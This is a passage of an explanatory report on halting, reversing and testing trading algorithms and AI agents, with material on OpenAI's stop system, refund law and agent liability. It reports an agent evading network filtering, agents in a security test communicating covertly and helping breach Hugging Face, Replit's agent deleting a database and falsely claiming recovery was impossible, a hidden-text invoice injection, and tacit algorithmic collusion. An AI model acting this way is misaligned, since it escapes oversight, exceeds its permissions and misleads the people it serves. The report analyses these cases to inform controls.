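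The regulation covers restarting in less detail. It specifies who re-enables a throttled strategy, but not who restarts an algorithm stopped in an emergency. A sensible policy would require someone other than the algorithm's trader to confirm that the firm has found the cause and knows its positions. The algorithm could then restart with much lower limits. Trading desks lose money while they are switched off, so it is best to settle these conditions before anyone is impatient to restart.

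### Thirty-five seconds at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes how the company controls its models from training to release. One of these controls is a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also halts it if Control Room itself fails.

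According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI's stop acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build one into a particular program. The infrastructure checks whether each job still has permission to run and briefly stores the answer, which delays the stop. OpenAI is trying to reduce that delay to zero.

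Suppose 1,000 agents each make a tool call every five seconds and keep running for 35 seconds after somebody decides to stop them. They would make 7,000 calls in that time. If 0.8% of those were irreversible, the share Anthropic found among its customers' agents, 56 irreversible actions would take effect after the decision to stop. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on one mathematical problem. At the same pace, they would make 70,000 calls in 35 seconds.

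Thirty-five seconds is still very short compared with the time it can take to reach the decision. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent in training used a gap in its network filtering to send questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, gives the timeline:

| Step | Time after the previous step |
|---|---|
| Monitoring raised an alert after the first successful question | About 12 minutes |
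| A member of staff acknowledged the alert | 3 minutes |
| Staff stopped the training run by hand | Almost 2.5 hours |

The run should have stopped automatically after the alert, but it didn't. As at Knight, people learned of the problem fairly quickly and then took far longer to stop it. A system like Control Room would help much more if they spent those hours looking for a way to stop the run than if they spent them deciding whether to stop it.

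OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October, added two independent layers of blocking, and decided never to resume training the model involved. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the pause, proposed that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Most plans for stopping AI lack such a condition for restarting. But OpenAI described full safety cases as a goal, and a developer that judges its own documents has an interest in restarting.

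### What keeps running after the agent stops

A halt to model output prevents an agent from writing new tool calls. It doesn't necessarily affect what the agent has already set in motion:

| What may continue | Why | How to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A command already sent, such as deleting an archive | The storage system carries it out without the model | Cancel it in the storage system |
| A program the agent started | It runs by itself | Shut down the computer it runs on |
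| A job scheduled for midnight | A separate scheduler starts it | Suspend everything the agent scheduled |
| A sub-agent at another company | That company runs its model | Withdraw the sub-agent's access, or ask the other company |

Permissions that expire make a system easier to stop. If a sub-agent's access to the company's files lasts five minutes unless the main agent renews it, stopping the main agent ends that access within five minutes, even if nobody knew the sub-agent existed. Control Room similarly requires a job to have continuing permission to run. But a fault in the permission system also stops healthy work. That interruption is tolerable in research, but less so when an agent is halfway through paying 3,000 salaries.

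Stopping a task partway can leave things worse than finishing it or never starting. Suppose an agent is moving customer records to a new database, deleting each batch from the old one after copying it. A sudden stop leaves some records in each database, and any program that reads only one will miss the rest. The agent should copy and check everything before deleting anything, so that stopping at any moment leaves at least one complete set. Where it can't work this way, the operator may have to let it reach the next safe point before stopping it, or stop it immediately and restore an earlier copy.

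Perez compares this with a process plant, where workers have to shut equipment down in the right sequence. The EU AI Act similarly requires that a high-risk system can halt "in a safe state", but doesn't define one. A safe state might mean no open orders and a hedged position for a trading algorithm, or no half-copied database for an agent. The developer has to define it for each task in advance, because nobody will have time during an emergency.

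Stopping an agent also depends on knowing whose it is. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a security test found a way to communicate, although they were meant to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and according to Perez, OpenAI took another four days to trace it to its own agents. An exchange, by contrast, knows which firm sent an order as soon as it arrives.

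The July agents also show why a list of expected faults makes a poor trigger. They had turned a service for storing software components into a message board, which probably nobody had expected. 日本時事新聞 reports that one early sign of trouble was that the service became unstable and stopped. Triggers based on effects, such as an unexpected connection to the internet, a burst of deletions or money leaving an account, can catch faults that nobody has imagined, just as a price threshold does. They will also stop some harmless work, but a short stop usually does much less harm to an agent's work than to a trader's.

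Perez used two language models to classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harmful AI by whether anyone stopped the system. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents Perez kept, nobody did. Cases involving AI agents mostly lacked the technical ability to stop them, while cases of economic and social harm mostly lacked legal authority or an institution to act. The share for AI faults in general is probably lower than 80%, because a fault that somebody stops within seconds may never be reported. The distinction between technical ability and legal authority is still useful, because a law that lets a minister order a shutdown won't help if the operator can't carry it out.

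### Who may order an AI system to stop

American politicians disagree about who should control a kill switch for AI. A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the Homeland Security secretary order a dangerous AI system to be slowed or shut down. Senator John Kennedy's bill, which Senator Rand Paul blocked in September 2026, would leave control with the companies. That month California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state officials to advance a kill switch for the most capable models and to check regularly that it works. Stan notes that a large model runs in many data centres, set up so that no single failure can stop it, and that its developer may not control all of them.

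Companies can usually act faster because they know their own systems, but they lose by stopping, while much of the harm from carrying on may fall on other people. Governments usually know less about the systems and lose less by stopping them. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't sort users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone, including those the order didn't cover. It restored access in stages, ending on 1 July, after training software to block the weakness that had prompted the order.

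It seems best to let many people stop an agent but only a few restart it. An operator who stops one by mistake usually loses only some time. But halting a stock market affects millions of people who did nothing wrong, so that decision should depend on a published threshold or be made by a senior official.

### Should faulty AI be able to halt the whole market?

The Bank of England is considering the market-wide halt that Breeden raised in June. It is also running simulations with Germany's central bank and the BIS Innovation Hub. According to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*, they want to find out which design features make agents trade as a herd.

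There is a good argument for a market-wide halt. When many firms' agents sell on the same news, each firm may see no reason to stop its own. If firms stop their agents one by one, they may remove the remaining buyers, as firms did in 2010. A market-wide halt applies to every firm at once and gives people time to check what their agents are doing. It would be a bigger change for London than for New York, because the London Stock Exchange pauses individual shares but has no market-wide halt based on a fall in an index.

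The main objection to a halt is that investors can't get out of their investments. A pension fund that has to raise £50 million by the end of the day will sell whatever is still trading, so a halt in shares may push prices down in bonds, currencies or foreign markets. In 2010 shares kept falling after the futures paused, though they had already been falling. British companies' shares also trade on other exchanges, and some trade in New York. If a halt covered only part of the market, AI agents would move to the rest within seconds, much faster than people would. An agent that can predict a halt may also sell before it starts, even if nobody designed the agent to do that.

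A halt for faulty AI also lacks a clear trigger. An exchange can measure a 7% fall exactly, but it can't determine within minutes that faulty AI caused it. Regulators took almost five months to publish their main explanation of the 2010 crash. European rules already require firms to identify the algorithm behind each order, which would help, but the label doesn't show which company's AI model the algorithm uses.

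Restarting trading could be harder with agents than with people. A nervous human trader may calm down or read the news during a 15-minute halt, but an agent whose instructions and data haven't changed may well send the same order as soon as trading resumes. The halt would then only postpone the selling, unless firms used the time to change their agents' instructions, lower their limits or switch them off.

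The Bank would do better to base any market-wide halt on prices, whatever caused them to move, and to use a separate, narrower control for AI. If firms recorded which model each algorithm relies on, regulators could order them to suspend any algorithm using a model known to be faulty, while everyone else kept trading. Investors could still sell to the remaining buyers, unless so many firms used the same model that suspending it left almost no one to trade with. The Bank would need to know how many firms use each model before it relied on such a control.

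## Reversing actions and deciding who bears the loss

Stopping a faulty system leaves its owner with whatever the system has already done. The owner may be able to undo some of it, and somebody has to pay for the rest:

lasting loss ≈ exposure − amount recovered + cost of recovering it

Trading firms recover most of the money in a mistaken position by trading in the opposite direction. Citigroup lost $48 million, or about 3%, on $1.4 billion of unintended sales, and Knight Capital lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions. Money sent to a fraudster is much harder to get back, and a leaked document can't be recovered at all.

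### Cancelling a mistaken trade

American exchanges and regulators can cancel a "clearly erroneous" trade. They judge whether a trade qualifies by its price, regardless of whether the trader meant to make it. FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities* covers off-exchange trades in listed securities, and the exchanges have similar rules.

FINRA won't review most trades made during normal hours, however mistaken they were, because price bands already stop most shares from trading far from their recent average. FINRA (2022) proposed this narrower rule when it made a long-running pilot permanent. The percentages below now apply mainly outside normal hours and to securities that have no price bands. They show how far a price must be from the last sale before FINRA treats the trade as an error:

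| Share price or event | Normal hours, no price bands | Outside normal hours |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| Over $25, up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Over $50 | 3% | 6% |
| 5 to 19 securities affected within five minutes | 10% | 10% |
| 20 or more securities affected within five minutes | 30% | 30% |

Suppose a stock last traded at $40 and an algorithm buys shares at 7 a.m. FINRA could cancel a purchase at $44, but one at $43.90 would normally stand. FINRA generally has to act within 30 minutes of learning of the trade, and even in extraordinary circumstances no later than the start of trading the next day.

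The threshold is highest for the largest events because cancelling thousands of trades can disrupt the market. A dealer who sells 10,000 shares at $10.40 may immediately buy replacements at $10.38. If an exchange cancels only the sale, the dealer is left with 10,000 unwanted shares and loses $3,800 if the price falls to $10.

After the flash crash of May 2010, exchanges chose the threshold for cancelling trades that same afternoon. According to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Clearly erroneous’ trades to be canceled after some stocks dive to pennies* (2010), they cancelled trades made in the 20 minutes after 2:40 p.m. if the price had moved by more than 60%. Boston Beer's shares had fallen from $56 to one cent. If $56 is taken as the starting price, someone who sold at $22 got the shares back, but a sale at $23 stood and left the seller with a loss of $33 a share. The regulators' staff report later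 warned that traders may hold back from trading if they don't know which trades will stand.

The rules were clearer by the time of Knight Capital's failure in 2012, and they left nearly all of its trades in place. NPR reported that the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, and only at prices at least 30% away from the day's opening price. Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital trading malfunction spooks trading on New York Stock Exchange* lists a cut-off of $5.91 for the gas producer Quicksilver Resources, whose shares had opened at about $4.55, so a trade at $5.90 stood. Knight had moved some prices by more than 10%, but seldom by 30%.

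Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, said SEC rules had "hamstrung" the exchange and argued, "If it's an error, you should be able to fix an error" (Fox Business' *Knight CEO*). Schapiro, still the SEC's chair, saw no good reason to "socialize the losses" from one firm's technology mistakes (Financial Planning's *Schapiro*).

Schapiro had the better argument. The people who traded with Knight had done nothing wrong, and many had probably made other trades that depended on those with Knight. If firms could cancel mistaken trades, they would also ask to cancel only the ones that lost money. They would keep the profits from the rest and have less reason to pay for good controls.

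### Cards, instant transfers and cryptocurrency

Card payments are the easiest to reverse. If a customer pays £300 for a jacket that never arrives, the customer's bank can take the money back through the card network, a process called a chargeback. The customer usually has about 120 days to complain, and the merchant can contest the claim with proof of delivery. If the merchant has gone bankrupt, the merchant's bank normally bears the loss, so it has reason to be careful about which merchants it serves.

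Instant transfers have no equivalent. The payer's bank can ask the recipient's bank to return the money, but a fraudster has often moved it on by then. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the British payments regulator commissioned, found that banks recovered 16% of the value of the scam payments that qualified for a refund. They got nothing back in 72% of claims. (APP stands for authorised push payment, a transfer that the victim approved.)

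Nobody can recall a bitcoin transfer once the network has confirmed it, so a theft victim depends on the recipient to send the money back. Companies that issue coins tied to the dollar can often freeze them, but this helps only if somebody reports the theft before the thief exchanges the coins.

### Britain's refund rule

Refunding a fraud victim moves the loss to somebody else but does not reverse the payment. Since October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to refund most people who were tricked into making a domestic transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. They normally have five business days to refund the customer and can deduct up to £100 unless the customer is vulnerable.

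Ramsey points out in *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*, written for the consumer group Which?, that the rule doesn't cover card payments, international transfers or cryptocurrency. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) originally planned a limit of £415,000 but lowered it to £85,000 after banks objected. The change affected few people, since Frontier Economics found that more than 99% of qualifying claims were below the lower limit.

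In the first 18 months, victims got back £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in qualifying scams (PSR, 2026). That is an average of about £1,050 for each of the 301,500 qualifying claims. Firms closed 82% of claims within five business days.

Victims as a whole got back a smaller share of their losses than the 88%. Frontier Economics counted all confirmed scam losses, including many that the rule excludes, and found that the share refunded rose from 54% to 65%. The share ranged from 21% to 94% at individual firms, partly because firms keep records differently.

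Banks had warned that guaranteed refunds would make customers careless. The PSR sees no sign of this, because firms rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care. That is weak evidence, because the rejection rate depends on each firm's policy as well as on how customers behave. One firm rejected over a quarter of its claims for lack of care, while others rejected none for that reason.

### Why paying refunds makes banks more careful

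Suppose a bank flags 1,000 payments of £2,000 each as risky, and 50 of them are scams. If it holds all 1,000 and phones the customers, it can stop half the scams, worth £50,000. A bank that owes no refunds saves no money by doing this. Under the British rule, the bank saves its half of the refunds, £25,000, so the calls save it money overall if they cost less than £25 each.

The receiving banks pay the other £25,000, so the sending bank still has less reason to act than if it paid the full amount. But splitting the cost gives receiving banks a reason to close accounts that criminals use. Before the rule, they could usually leave the refund to the victim's bank.

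Banks do seem to have responded this way. One firm told Frontier Economics that the prospect of paying refunds led its chief executive to review its fraud controls. The firm added detection models, clearer warnings and a way to hold risky payments, and its losses were about 50% below its forecast. The banks that changed most were generally those that had previously refunded the fewest victims.

Across the market, the value of scams fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, compared with 2023. Banks spent an estimated £44 million to £56 million more a year on prevention and administration. Frontier Economics therefore puts the net benefit at £17 million to £29 million a year.

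UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade body, disputes this and reports that this type of fraud rose by 19% in 2025. The figures differ partly because UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the victim pays. If someone put money into a fake investment in June 2024 and discovered the fraud 18 months later, UK Finance would include the case in its 2025 total. Frontier Economics would leave it out, because it compared only losses that victims reported within six months.

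The fall therefore looks real for scams that people discover quickly, but nobody yet knows what happened to those that take longer to discover. It is also hard to say how much of the fall the refund rule caused, because the rule applied to every bank from the same day, leaving no comparison group, and the power to hold suspicious payments started that month too. Frontier Economics notes that fraud fell most at the banks where it had been highest, which fits its explanation, but unusually high figures often fall anyway. Some criminals probably switched to payments that the rule doesn't cover.

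Refunds can also make a bank too cautious, because it must reimburse victims of the scams it misses but need not compensate honest customers for inconvenience. Frontier Economics found that risky payments faced more obstacles but saw little evidence of wider harm, and use of Faster Payments kept growing. The PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a consultation on changes for December 2026 and a decision for May 2027.

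### Undoing an AI agent's work

Whether a company can undo an AI agent's mistake depends mostly on what data the company saved beforehand. Restoring a backup returns all the data to an earlier state, which also removes any correct changes made since. Suppose an agent corrupts 300 customer addresses at 10:00 and somebody notices at 16:00. Restoring the 09:59 backup repairs the addresses but erases the 900 genuine orders placed since then. A version history, which keeps every earlier value of each record, lets the company restore just the 300 addresses.

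It can be hard to find out what is recoverable, as happened when Replit's coding agent deleted a live database in July 2025. The database belonged to the investor Jason Lemkin and listed about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

When Lemkin asked about restoring the data, the agent replied that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and promised a refund. The company also began working on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

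The data survived because Replit's platform kept earlier versions that the agent hadn't destroyed. An owner who had believed the agent might have spent weeks rebuilding the list by hand. After an accident, people should check the storage system itself for earlier copies, because a model can give a confident but wrong description of a system's features. The agent also shouldn't have permission to delete the backups.

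Backups can fail even when no AI agent is involved. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, deleted its main database by mistake. The company then found that none of its regular backup methods was working properly. It restored a copy that an engineer happened to have made about six hours earlier, and lost the changes its users had made since.

Some actions can't be undone but can be offset by another action, which programmers call a compensating action. An agent that books the wrong flight can cancel it, for a fee. One that pays an invoice twice can request a refund, though the supplier has to agree. An accountant corrects a wrong entry by adding an opposite one, so that the record shows both.

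A compensating action is a new action and can go wrong too, as Knight's attempted repair did. An agent that has misread a situation may misread it again while repairing the damage, so its repairs need the same limits and approvals as its ordinary work.

| What the agent did | What people can do afterwards | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Changed or deleted a file | Restore an earlier version | Any work since the last saved version |
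| Ordered the wrong goods | Return them | Postage and delay |
| Sent an instant payment to a fraudster | Ask the recipient's bank to return it | Most of the money, on average |
| Emailed a client list to a stranger | Apologise and ask the stranger to delete it | The stranger has still seen it |
| Published a password | Replace the password | Anything a thief did in the meantime |

### Firms that buy their trading algorithms

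ESMA's briefing says that an investment firm using another company's algorithm remains "fully and solely responsible" for complying with the European trading rules. The firm must understand the algorithm well enough to control it, and its contract must let it suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent. If one firm's algorithm generates an order and another firm executes it, the firm that executes it is responsible too.

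The party that answers to the regulator isn't always the one that finally pays. A firm that loses £5 million because of a supplier's bug may be able to sue, but software contracts often limit the supplier's liability to about a year's fees. If a year's fees are £200,000, the firm bears the other £4.8 million, so it has good reason to test the algorithm before using it.

The CFA Institute's *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026) argues that when an AI agent places the trades, people must answer for the system's design, meaning its limits, its permissions and who may change them. That seems right, because nobody approved the individual trades. The paper cites the investment firm Two Sigma, where a researcher altered live trading models for nearly four years without adequate oversight. Two Sigma paid $90 million to settle the SEC's case.

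### When a shopping agent gets it wrong

Responsibility is less clear when a customer's own agent makes a purchase. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* gives the example of a very small business that lets an agent pay routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text telling the agent to use new bank details, and the agent pays the fraudster.

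British law offers two ways to get the money back, but neither clearly works here. A bank must refund an unauthorised payment, but it can argue that the business authorised this one in advance by giving the agent the job. The refund rule for scams applies when a fraudster deceives a consumer, which includes very small businesses, but here the fraudster deceived only the software.

The FCA published guidance on AI agents in November 2026. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that firms whose agents move money, arrange loans or invest must work out which of these activities need FCA permission. This could bring some AI developers under financial regulation, but it doesn't decide who bears the loss from a fraudulent invoice. The Treasury has planned since 2024 to move much of Britain's payments law into the FCA's rules, where it would be easier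 to update.

Under American law, a customer's liability depends on how the agent pays. A credit card holder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use. For debit cards and bank transfers, under official guidance, customers who give someone access to their account are liable even if that person exceeds their instructions, until they tell the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. Officials wrote this guidance with people in mind, and courts might not extend it to software. If they did, a customer who told an agent to spend $100 could be liable for the full amount if it spent $900.

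European customers can return most goods they buy online within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, and British customers have a similar right. This lets customers undo many of an AI agent's ordinary mistakes, such as buying the wrong shoes, but it doesn't cover concert tickets or a hotel room on a fixed date.

In November 2025, EU negotiators agreed new payment rules that would make banks refund customers deceived by someone posing as their bank. They would also let banks recover money from online platforms that knew about fraudulent content and left it up. Like the British rule, these rules apply to cases where a person is deceived.

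The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. Nannini and colleagues list it among the laws affecting agents. If a defective agent destroys a family's photo archive, the family may be able to claim against the developer. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as an agent overpaying for a holiday.

### What each side wants

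Customers want their money back if an agent ignores their instructions, since they can't inspect the model that made the mistake. Merchants reply that they delivered what the agent ordered, and they may lose both the goods and the money in a chargeback. OpenAI designed its shopping service so that the merchant handles payment, delivery and returns, while ChatGPT acts for the customer. The developer is therefore not a party to the sale, although it has the most control over the agent's behaviour.

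Banks are wary of covering losses caused by other companies' software. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, warned customers in October about "rogue agents" and the risk of a "liability transfer", RUSI reports. UK Finance already complains that only banks refund scam victims, while most scams start online or by phone. In November, a panel at an American banking conference discussed the problem that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised (PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026)).

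A fair rule would charge the loss to whoever could most easily have prevented it:

| What went wrong | Who should pay | What would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| The merchant charged more than the agreed price | Merchant | The signed basket |
| The bank allowed a payment above the customer's cap | Bank | The cap and the payment record |
| The agent ignored a clear instruction | Developer | The instruction and the agent's log |
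| The instruction was vague and the agent made a reasonable choice | Customer | The same two records |
| Hidden text in an invoice misled the agent | Developer, and the bank if it ignored a name mismatch | The invoice, the agent's log and the result of the name check |

The cases in the third and fourth rows will cause the most arguments. If a customer asks for "a cheap flight to Rome" and the agent buys one for $400 with two stops, either side could claim to be right. Signed spending mandates help when they contain a price and a date that software can compare with the purchase. For small amounts, it would probably be cheaper for the bank to refund the customer first and settle with the developer afterwards, as British banks do with each other.

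### When the liable party can't pay

If companies paid for all the harm their systems caused, regulators could arguably leave the choice of safeguards to them. The British refund rule partly supports this, since banks improved their controls without the PSR specifying which ones. But the losses it covers are small, frequent and affordable. At most of the firms Frontier Economics examined, annual refund costs fell or rose by less than 0.5% of revenue, and the largest rise was 2.6%.

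The incentive weakens when a company could cause more harm than it can pay for. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Suppose a start-up with £1 million in assets runs payment agents, and there is a 1% chance each year of a fault that costs other people £50 million. The expected harm is £500,000 a year, but the start-up can lose only its £1 million, so its expected cost is £10,000 a year. It won't spend £100,000 a year on a control that would prevent the fault, although the control would prevent five times that amount in expected harm.

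Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer covering the full £50 million would charge for the risk and probably insist on the control. But insurers price risks from past claims, and AI agents have a short history. One fault in a widely used model could also lead thousands of customers to claim on the same day. A hard limit on how much the start-up's agents can commit before somebody checks them is more dependable. If that limit is £1 million, the start-up can pay for the largest loss they could cause.

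Even a company that bears its whole loss may not prevent it. Knight paid for its own mistake, its shareholders lost about 70% of their investment, and it survived only because other firms put in $400 million. Its managers had a strong financial reason to connect the $2 million limit to an automatic control, but they hadn't done it. The threat of ruin gave them a motive to look for faults, but they could still miss one.

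## Testing controls, and testing many systems together

A firm can find many such faults by testing its controls before it needs them. If Knight Capital had pushed a test copy of the account past its $2 million limit, it would have seen that orders kept going out.

### What a trading firm has to test

The European Commission's RTS 6 requires an investment firm to test a trading algorithm before release and again after every substantial update. The tests must check that the algorithm does nothing unintended, keeps working in a stressed market and can be switched off in those conditions. The firm must run them on a system separate from live trading. It must also record what changed, when, who changed it and who approved it.

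Retesting helps only if it covers everything the update affects, including code no longer in use, such as the old function behind Knight's unwanted orders. Deleting unused code is safest.

Once a year, the firm must check that its systems and controls can handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the past six months. If its busiest day brought 40 million messages, it tests with 80 million. The test covers the algorithms, the monitoring and the kill switch. Including the monitoring matters because Knight's monitoring tool fell behind when trading was heavy.

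The six-month window can make this test too easy. Suppose a firm handled 100 million messages in one day during a market crash eight months ago, and at most 40 million a day since. Doubling the six-month peak gives 80 million, fewer than the firm has already handled in a day. The firm would do better to double the volume of its busiest day on record.

Volume is only one thing to test. Several failures described earlier suggest other tests, most of them cheap:

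| Test | What it would probably have revealed |
|---|---|
| Push a test account past its limit | Knight's limit blocked nothing |
| Enter a huge basket of shares with the price feed off | Citigroup's London desk had no hard limit on a basket's total value |
| Restore last night's backup on a spare computer | GitLab's regular backups didn't work |
| Set off the alert that should stop an AI training run | OpenAI's automatic stop didn't work |

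### Rehearsing a shutdown

RTS 6 also requires a yearly test of the firm's plans for shutting down an algorithm and managing the orders and positions it leaves behind. A useful way to rehearse is to start a fault on a test system without warning the staff on duty, and time each step.

Suppose the alert takes 4 seconds, somebody answers it after 3 minutes, the decision to stop takes another 9 minutes and the cancellation takes 20 seconds. The total is 744 seconds. If the algorithm can build up $50,000 of positions a second, the exposure is about $37 million. A firm that can accept only $10 million needs its staff to stop the algorithm within 200 seconds, or a hard limit that stops it without them.

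The firm should repeat the rehearsal with the usual supervisor away, as Citigroup's usual monitoring team was in May 2022. Staff who know rehearsals happen are probably more alert than usual, so response times in a real incident will tend to be longer. A rehearsal for stopping an AI agent should begin while the agent has a long command running and a sub-agent at work, because a stop can easily leave both running.

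### Small changes that add up

A firm that retrains an AI model every month changes it slightly each time. ESMA's February 2026 briefing warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. The briefing defines a material change as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk or compliance with the rules. Its examples include new decision rules, new markets, different alert thresholds, a different data supplier and retraining a machine-learning component.

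Suppose each month's retraining makes an algorithm's largest position 4% bigger, and the firm runs a full test only when a new version differs from the previous one by more than 10%. The firm will never run the test, even though the largest position will have grown by 60% after a year. If the firm instead compares each version with the last one it fully tested, the difference will pass 10% in the third month.

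ESMA doesn't prescribe a method for catching this, but a firm could do the following:

1. Keep a copy of the last fully tested version and a fixed set of test days, including a calm day, a crash and a day with missing prices.
2. After each recalibration, run the new version and the saved one on those days, and compare their orders, positions and losses.
3. Decide in advance how large a difference triggers a full test, and block the release until the new version passes.
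4. Replace the saved copy only after a full test, and run one at least once a year anyway.

The crash day is essential, because two versions can trade almost identically in calm markets and very differently in a panic.

A supplier may also change a model that a firm relies on. In *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, Aldridge and Krawciw (2026) imagine a hedge fund whose trading signal depends on another company's language model. If that company upgraded the model, the fund's returns could change without setting off an alert, because no single part of the system would be broken. The fund should therefore run its test days regularly, even when it has changed nothing itself. Aldridge and Krawciw also propose an alarm that tracks how strongly a strategy's decisions vary with its costs and compares this with the level at the last validation. A firm can calculate this measure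 from its own records without seeing inside the model, but they have tried the alarm only on synthetic data.

### Why firms that pass alone can fail together

Suppose each of 100 firms has a 1% chance each day of a fault that makes it sell £10 million of shares. Each firm could reasonably accept that risk. If the faults are unrelated, about one firm sells on an average day, and the chance of 20 selling together is practically zero. If all 100 use the same model and it makes the same mistake everywhere, there is a 1% chance each day that they sell £1 billion at once. The risk at each firm is the same in both cases, so testing one firm can't show which case applies.

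Each firm's limits also count only its own orders. Even if all 100 firms had a hard limit of £15 million, none of the limits would block anything.

Firms that use different models can still set off each other's sales, because one firm's sales can push a price down to the level at which another has to sell. This happened in cryptocurrency markets in October 2025, when traders' positions were forcibly closed. A firm that tests its algorithm on past prices will miss this effect, because past prices don't react to new orders.

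Something similar happened in August 2007, when one or more large funds had to sell shares quickly and losses spread to many separately managed funds that held similar shares. Aldridge and Krawciw cite this episode, which traders call the "quant meltdown", as the closest precedent for crowding among AI agents.

There is some evidence that AI models are less independent than their number suggests. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, cite a finding that ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were worth about 1.4 independent ones. The usual formula for this is

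effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

where N is the number of forecasters and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With ten forecasters, a correlation of about 0.68 gives 1.4. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised the same concern in November about traders who rely on a few models trained on overlapping data, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

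### Experiments with AI traders

Wang and Saxena measured how three language models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google, would trade a single shareholding. All three sold everything after reading one fake headline, and did the same after reading the fake press release that in 2000 cost the American company Emulex $2.2 billion in market value within 16 minutes.

Wang and Saxena then put hundreds of agents that decided in the same way into a simulated market. With 400 agents, the fake headline crashed the market in every run, because each agent sold its whole holding in one order and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle. In another test, without fake news, the 400 agents used a model that sells when prices fall. They deepened a crash the size of the one in May 2010 from 9.2% to 17.3%.

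The trading pause that American exchanges apply to large stocks didn't start in any of the 300 runs with the headline, perhaps because the selling ended before the required 15 seconds had passed. Two controls outside the model removed both effects: an automatic freeze on orders that doesn't wait for the model to respond, and a hard limit on losses.

Few published designs have such controls. Wang and Saxena examined 15 and found none that described a halt independent of the model. Seven came with code, but none of that code enforced a position or loss limit outside the model. The code also couldn't send orders to an exchange. A firm would have to add that part itself and might add limits at the same time, but it would be unwise to assume so.

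Even a warning can make similar agents crowd together. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 agents based on one of OpenAI's GPT models chose between two roads. When the researchers added a sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, the agents avoided the nearly empty road. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. The warning shifted the choices of two other model families in the same direction, but those agents did not get stuck on one road. A regulator or broker that sends every trading agent the same warning in a crisis could cause a similar problem, so it should test the message on a group of agents first.

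Small differences between agents may help them divide themselves between options. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine identical agents that had to do this to complete up to eight jobs. Groups using one model, Sol, completed six jobs on average. When each agent also saw a different number, they completed 7.25. When all nine saw the same number, they completed 5.12, so the variety helped. Another model, Haiku, made the same choice in every condition. A broker could similarly have its customers' agents check the news at different times, but should test whether this works with the models those agents use.

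### Collusion without an agreement

Trading systems can also harm a market without causing a crash. The economists Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated traders who had private information about a share's value and used algorithms that learned by trial and error. According to Aldridge and Krawciw's summary of the work, the algorithms earned more than they would have by competing, although they never communicated and nobody had instructed them to cooperate.

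Traders can earn more by cooperating. Suppose two traders know that a share priced at £9 is worth £10, and that every 2,500 shares they buy raise the price by £1.

| Shares each trader buys | Price they pay | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 1,000 | £9.80 | £200 and £200 |
| 500 and 500 | £9.40 | £300 and £300 |
| 1,000 and 500 | £9.60 | £400 and £200 |

Two trading algorithms do better if both hold back, but each can gain by buying more. Dou, Goldstein and Ji found two ways in which algorithms kept holding back. In the first, they learned to all trade heavily for a while if the price suggested that somebody had done so, which made cheating unprofitable.

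The second way needs no strategy. An algorithm tries buying 1,000 shares, loses money because of unrelated bad luck, and wrongly learns that large orders are unprofitable. If it never tries 1,000 again, it will keep buying 500. When several algorithms make this mistake, they all earn more, so their results give them no reason to correct it.

This harms other investors because prices reflect less of what the informed traders know, and trading becomes harder for everyone else. A firm reviewing its own algorithm would find modest orders, good profits and no contact with rivals. To detect the problem, it could run several copies of the algorithm against one another and compare their profits with what they would earn if they were competing. If the profits stay too high, the firm should test whether the other copies react when one trades more heavily.

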